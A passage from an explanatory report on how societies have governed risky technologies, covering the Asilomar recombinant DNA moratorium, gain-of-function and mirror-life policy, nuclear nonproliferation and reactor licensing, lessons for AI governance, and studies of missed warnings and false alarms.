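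In its letter, the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that its request would mean postponing or abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

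Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them observed the moratorium. TIME's *Doomsday* found no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany. Scientists could agree more easily because only a few groups were planning such work, and Cohen and Boyer, who led the field, had both signed the letter. The two types of experiment were also narrow enough for researchers to tell whether the moratorium affected their own plans.

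### Matching containment to the hazard

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended. After four days most of the scientists agreed that research should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the central principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

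| Experiment | Containment recommended at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal: laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | At least low: also no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Moderate: also gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
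| Creating an organism that could do severe harm | High: also airlocks, showers on leaving, and weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make a harmful product | None: defer the experiment |

DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than DNA from frogs or insects to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so experiments with it needed stricter precautions. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates were at first largely intuitive. They therefore wanted precautions to be strictest at the beginning and regularly reassessed as people learned more.

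The scientists at Asilomar considered biological barriers more important than airlocks and filters. Bacteria that cannot survive outside a laboratory do little harm if they escape, even through a worker's mistake. Researchers can also alter the rings of DNA that carry new genes so that the rings do not pass to other bacteria.

The NIH guidelines of mid-1976 gave each type of experiment one rating for physical containment, from P1 to P4, and another for biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm this survival rate.

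A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten EK2 bacteria would survive a spill of that size, and about 100,000 would survive a spill of 10 litres. A weakened strain therefore gives much less protection at industrial scale, which is one reason for the special limit on large cultures.

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, but the NIH funded most of it and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines.

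### How the rules were relaxed

Berg and colleagues had thought that many of the hazards might be smaller than feared, and had asked for research to find out. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that ordinary recombinant DNA experiments would not turn the K-12 strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested one of the feared cases in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. The mice did not become infected.

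The mouse experiment was a type that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer until they understood the hazards better. Unlike an outright ban, the guidelines allowed such tests. The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. The NIH guidelines appeared about 17 months later, but most work could go ahead in the meantime under the Asilomar safeguards. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" but doesn't estimate how much progress was lost. Human insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The stricter rules for some experiments lasted for years, and it is harder to judge how much they slowed research.

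The guidelines still apply, though they have been heavily amended. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all laboratory biohazards, including natural pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Success, false alarm or narrow exercise?

Asilomar's admirers see it as a model of precaution. The rules were stricter for more worrying experiments, and the NIH relaxed them when the evidence changed. The National Library of Medicine says that a common set of rules helped research progress safely and did much to calm the public.

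Asilomar can be read less flatteringly as a false alarm, since the experiments that most laboratories wanted to do proved safe, as many scientists had predicted. But a seven-month pause was a minor setback compared with even a small chance of spreading a new disease. Putting most kinds of DNA into weakened bacteria proved safe, but some fears about other genetic engineering were justified. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, describe how Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus in 2001 and accidentally raised its death rate to 60 percent, even in mice that were immune to the original version.

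Other critics argue that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. The historian Luis Campos, interviewed by Ornes (2026) for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Technical questions dominated, and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. Campos adds that the participants began to write guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

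The conference statement also deals with accidents and does not mention weapons. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, even though it had signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The public had more say in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

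These criticisms are fair, but the narrow agenda helps explain why the scientists could agree in four days. They knew how to make a laboratory safer, but they had no special knowledge of how to stop a government from building weapons and no power to do so.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Supporters argued that such experiments show how flu viruses adapt to new hosts and so help with vaccines and outbreak monitoring. According to Beckstead and Ord, opponents replied that the experiments contribute little to vaccine development, that laboratories often analyse samples from natural outbreaks too late for the results to be useful, and that a mutation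 that is dangerous in one strain may have a different effect in another.

Asilomar's most important safeguard was to use bacteria that die outside the laboratory. This works for copying genes but is of little use for studying how flu spreads between mammals, because that research needs a virus that spreads. Safety then depends mostly on physical containment, which can fail through human error or faulty equipment even in the most secure laboratories.

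In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause lasted more than three years, compared with seven months for the 1974 moratorium. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a policy under which health officials reviewed such projects before funding them.

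A broader policy from 2024 never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared for its planned start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky research on viruses.

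The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

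If one of these outcomes is merely possible, a single independent body must review the experiment before an agency can fund it. Researchers who discover that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued eight days later, said that projects the agency had already paused would stay paused until it had its own rules. Federal agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

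### Why there was less agreement this time

Public funders have as much leverage over this research as they had over recombinant DNA, but the other conditions for agreement are weaker. Changing a virus so that it infects a new species could be a dangerous experiment or a routine step towards a vaccine, depending on the virus and the change. The 2026 policy deliberately replaces lists of pathogens with judgements about risk. Under its definitions, an experiment is potentially dangerous if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", a phrase that two careful committees could easily interpret differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

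Scientists also disagree about what society would lose by giving up the research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes objections from the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the ban to hamper the response to future outbreaks and would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. If the microbiology society is right, the ban could contribute to the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. The policy does allow work on essential medical countermeasures, but the boundary between this work and banned research is disputed.

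The policy also leaves a gap in the oversight of private research. An institution that accepts federal life sciences funding must report dangerous experiments even when others pay for them, but the government only encourages fully private laboratories to follow similar procedures. According to the policy itself, stopping dangerous experiments at those laboratories would require legislation.

### The mirror life warning

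Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because that would require reversing all these molecules at once.

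In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains how they could cause harm. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying in many species of animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them.

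Mirror bacteria could survive in a world full of food with the wrong handedness, because some nutrients have no handedness and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on them. Scientists could also engineer a mirror strain to digest ordinary sugar. Adamala and colleagues stress that their analysis is uncertain, but they explain how a disaster might happen much more specifically than Taleb and colleagues did for genetically modified crops.

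Some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. According to Ornes, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist among them, proposed the idea to the US National Science Foundation at a 2019 workshop. The foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells. One of the recipients was Kate Adamala, later the first author of the warning. When the biologist Kevin Esvelt began to raise concerns, he and the microbiologist David Relman asked specialists to find a flaw in the argument. None of the specialists Relman first consulted could find one. So many scientists changed their minds against their own interests that there is good reason to take the warning seriously, but experiments are still needed.

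Asilomar relied on containment to manage an uncertain hazard, but Adamala and colleagues reject that approach for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Even if it held, another laboratory could remove it fairly easily once the first mirror bacterium existed. The 38 scientists therefore recommend banning research that aims to create mirror organisms and restricting a few key steps towards them, such as making a complete mirror genome. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

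### What institutions have done

In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings. Participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refused to fund work towards mirror organisms. The US policy of July 2026 classifies creating them as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it either.

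Others have done less. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the UK's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. An international group that includes Chinese scientists is preparing policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

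Scientists agreed quickly on the basic point because they had little to give up. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria. They estimated that making them would take more than ten years, or perhaps less with $500 million to $1 billion in funding. Few funders could pay that much, so a refusal by the largest ones would be a serious obstacle. Ordinary chemistry can also provide the main expected benefit, mirror molecules for medicine. By contrast, when governments began to discuss controlling nuclear weapons, the weapons already existed and gave their owners a military advantage.

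### Where should the line be?

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and has urged colleagues not to let anxiety guide their decisions. Others point out that some natural sugar molecules exist in both mirror-image forms and that the immune system can recognise both.

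Researchers can settle part of this dispute without building anything dangerous. For example, they could expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules and see whether the cells respond. Computer simulations already suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland notes that the evidence on immune evasion is weaker. Fady's think tank has drawn up a list of safe experiments and offers grants for them. No such test could show how a living mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or an ocean, so some uncertainty will remain.

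The hardest practical question is whether to make mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can. It would also be a major step towards a mirror organism. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell, and wants the research to continue. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if scientists never put them into a living or synthetic cell. That compromise would preserve the medical benefits, but it would depend on every laboratory with the technology keeping to it.

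## What did the control of nuclear technology achieve and cost?

Like the biologists, the diplomats who tried to control atomic weapons after 1945 needed everyone to keep to an agreement. The United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and other countries could learn to build them. Bombs and power stations both use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but a nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity, while a reactor accident can ruin a region. Governments tried to limit the number of countries with bombs, and they let companies build power stations under licence.

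### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. They first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check compliance. They unanimously rejected it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

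A country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what it planned to do next. They might need 300 people to watch a single uranium enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to know as much as the plant's own engineers, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. But people with those skills would not want to spend their careers auditing.

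The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to countries and companies. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions, because a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

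### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

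The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. The American plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and admit foreign officials while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with two abstentions, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and they never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

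A less demanding American plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Gromyko concluded 40 years later that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

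Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the US administration had also lost any hope of agreement it once had. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it remarkable that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

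### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and governments settled for nonproliferation, a policy of limiting who else could get them. The resulting *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 (text from UNODA) recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from every member, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

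Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them argues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, which gave both an interest in stopping the weapons from spreading further. The treaty also left enrichment under national control, which the consultants of 1946 had thought no inspectors could make safe.

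### What inspectors can check

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. Enriching uranium takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes are expensive and hard to hide, so the material is a bottleneck that inspectors can monitor. They compare a country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

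The bottleneck is weaker for a country that already enriches uranium for power stations. Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235 requires removing about 825 of every 1,000 atoms, and reaching 90 percent requires removing only about 167 more. A country can therefore do most of the enrichment legally, under inspection, and then leave the treaty.

Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. In 2024, 137 countries had both this protocol and a full inspection agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

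When a country stops cooperating, the IAEA can report the refusal but cannot force its way in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Inspectors have also been unable to visit an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

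### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. When diplomats proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some forecasts put the number at 25 to 30 within 20 years, according to an encyclopedia article on doc.surf. Almost 60 years later, nine countries have them: the five powers recognised by the treaty, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

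The number of nuclear powers matters because any two of them could in principle fight a nuclear war. Nine countries form 36 pairs, but 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would never come close to war, but there would be many more chances for a crisis or a mistake.

The treaty probably explains only part of the gap between forecast and outcome. Many forecasters counted countries that could build a bomb, and most of these turned out not to want one. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. The countries most determined to have the bomb also avoided the treaty's limits. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

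The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it easier for countries to forgo nuclear weapons, because inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours were doing the same. It also gave the United States and others a legal basis for putting pressure on countries that cheated. How much credit the treaty deserves is a matter of judgement, since we can't know what would have happened without it. Even if it stopped only three or four countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, the benefit was large compared with the cost of inspections.

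Many countries also resent the treaty's permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, especially as the nuclear powers have not disarmed. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, counts about 12,187 warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. In May 2026 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a joint statement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a quarrel over Iran as one of the main reasons. Iran objected that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked sites under IAEA safeguards. If other governments conclude that accepting inspections does not protect them, they will have less reason to stay in the treaty.

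### Licensing a reactor before it runs

Governments regulated nuclear power much less strictly than nuclear weapons, but more strictly than most industries. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can build or run a reactor. The company has to show that the plant could withstand a set of possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and that several barriers separate the fuel from the public.

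Regulators also use probabilistic risk assessment, a method that a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen applied to whole reactors in 1975. Analysts start with a fault, list the safety systems that should respond, and multiply the probabilities of failure along each path to a meltdown. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail once in 10,000. But if a flood also has a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling both, the risk of losing both pumps is 11 times as high. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at Fukushima.

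Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then, five large power reactors have melted down worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is about one for every 4,000 years of reactor operation. The comparison is rough, because the team had studied only two American designs, but a review in 1978 had already found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The method was still useful, because the team had used it to identify small leaks and human error as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island a year after the review.

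### The cap on liability

No insurer in the 1950s would cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress therefore limited the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. Congress renewed the system in 2024 for another 40 years.

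The Act guarantees victims some money quickly, and it gives every reactor owner a reason to care about safety at other plants. But the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion in 2016, almost 12 times the American liability cap. The public bears the risk of damage above the cap, which amounts to a subsidy. Because liability does little to prevent the largest accidents, nuclear safety depends mainly on licensing and inspection.

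### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 TWh a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Deaths per 8 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 197 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, but only a few hundred from Chernobyl. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths are much higher. If the true number were 60,000, one of the higher estimates, nuclear power would have caused about 0.6 deaths per TWh over its history. It would still be safer than gas and about 40 times safer than coal. The coal figure comes from European plants and would be lower for plants with the best filters.

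### How far did regulation raise building costs?

American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, while regulators were adding requirements and ordering changes to plants already under construction. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work, and interest on their loans built up during the delays. Costs rose further after Three Mile Island.

Safety rules were only one cause of the rise in nuclear plant costs. Engineers led by Philip Eash-Gates and Jessika Trancik reported in *Joule* in 2020 that over half of the increase at US plants between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Regulators require extra supervision and paperwork, so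 rules may also have caused some of the costs outside the hardware, which makes the effect of regulation hard to isolate.

South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, reduced its costs by building similar plants one after another. By contrast, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their owners had received a licence in 2012, before most of the delays. The builders had started with an unfinished design and suppliers with little recent nuclear experience.

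### Loosening the rules, 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, passed with bipartisan support in 2024, lowered fees for companies developing new types of reactor. It also required the NRC to regulate in a way that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to completely revise its rules by November 2026.

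Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. Under this assumption, if a dose of 1,000 units gives one person a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer, then a single unit given to each of a million people causes 50 deaths. Critics say the assumption makes companies spend heavily to prevent trivial doses. But studies of small doses are too imprecise to rule out the 50 deaths, and a committee of the US National Academies supported the assumption in 2006.

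Faster decisions would reduce interest costs and uncertainty, but they would not have solved Vogtle's problems. Critics also worry about the commission's independence, particularly since Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025. An accident after a rushed approval could set the industry back for decades, as Three Mile Island did.

### Did caution kill more people than it saved?

Supporters of nuclear power argue that excessive caution has caused deaths, because countries that did not build reactors burned more coal. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha calculated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year. These deaths get little attention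 because nobody can tell which patients with heart or lung disease would have lived without the added pollution.

Defenders of the rules reply that nuclear power is safe partly because of them. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside despite the meltdown, while the reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building. The low death rate of licensed reactors is therefore poor evidence of how safe they would be without licensing.

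Both arguments can be right, because early rules may save far more lives than later ones. Suppose that a meltdown kills 10,000 people, that a reactor runs for 60 years, and that coal replaces any power it fails to produce. Rules that reduce the chance of a meltdown from one in 1,000 a year to one in 10,000 save about 540 lives per reactor, which justifies a delay of almost three years. Removing the remaining risk would save only another 60 lives, which would not justify a four-month delay.

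The result depends heavily on what replaces the reactor. If gas replaces it, the first set of rules justifies a delay of up to 24 years. If wind power does, a delay causes hardly any deaths. These calculations leave out climate change, which favors building reactors quickly, and the loss of homes and land after an accident, which favors caution. The evidence supports strict licensing, but not every requirement that regulators added to it.

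### What carries over to AI

Some proposals to stop dangerous AI from spreading treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium. Companies need large numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, and only a few firms can make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. An even greater difference, which Hatz takes from one of the works in the review, is that anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them, while someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb. Controls on chips may therefore limit who can train a model, but they do much less once its weights are public.

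Verification would also be harder, because the same chips and much of the same software have both harmless and dangerous uses. The consultants of 1946 rejected inspection alone for a similar reason. According to one work in Hatz's review, inspectors could still manage if they concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. The IAEA's experience supports developing methods in advance, since the agency gained stronger powers only after it had missed Iraq's programme.

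The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first nuclear explosion. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm worldwide, but warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so easily. Governments also owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most AI and already earn money from it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the great powers had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before they began to negotiate. They also note that a country gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, while more capable AI may keep bringing an advantage. If it does, rivals would have less reason to stop developing it.

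Licensing may be easier to adapt than the treaty. Hatz finds researchers fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety rules, for example by making developers show that risks are below a set limit and report near misses. But reactor engineers can calculate how a core will behave and have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable way to work out the chance of a catastrophe, so a regulator who set a limit of one in 10,000 a year could not tell whether a model met it.

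## How much evidence should a warning of catastrophe need?

If nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe, governments have to decide how much weight to give a warning. They can look at how often past warnings were right, or examine the reasoning behind a particular warning or reassurance. Officials have often acted too late against dangerous products, but governments can't use that record to estimate how likely a new technology is to cause human extinction. Calculations can also mislead, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is often much larger than the tiny probability experts announce.

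### Two missed warnings

The best-known study of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency commissioned 14 case studies for the first volume. According to the closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, their authors had to say when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it.

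In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain limited dust in asbestos factories in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee set up by the US Surgeon General studied the question for a few months and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, most of which the lead industry funded for the next four decades. The United States began to phase out leaded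 petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### A warning that governments acted on

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

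When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The governments acted on a well-understood chemical mechanism and a worrying measurement, and they started with a partial cut. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed in 1990 to end production. According to United Nations estimates cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Even so, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover fully until the 2060s.

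### Was the year 2000 problem a false alarm?

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Experts warned that power grids, banks and hospitals might fail, and governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less for the year 2000 computer bug than the United States did and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied on software that suppliers had already fixed, and had fewer old programs of their own. The fault was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and an unrepaired hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test.

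The disagreement over the year 2000 problem is about how much of the repair work could have waited until something broke. It is hard to resolve because successful repairs removed the evidence that they had been necessary. According to edie, the European Environment Agency listed the problem as a possible false alarm for later study.

### Four false alarms out of 88

For the 2001 volume, the agency asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore made a systematic search, reported in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from a handful of authors.

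Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national agencies and finally on individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
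| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
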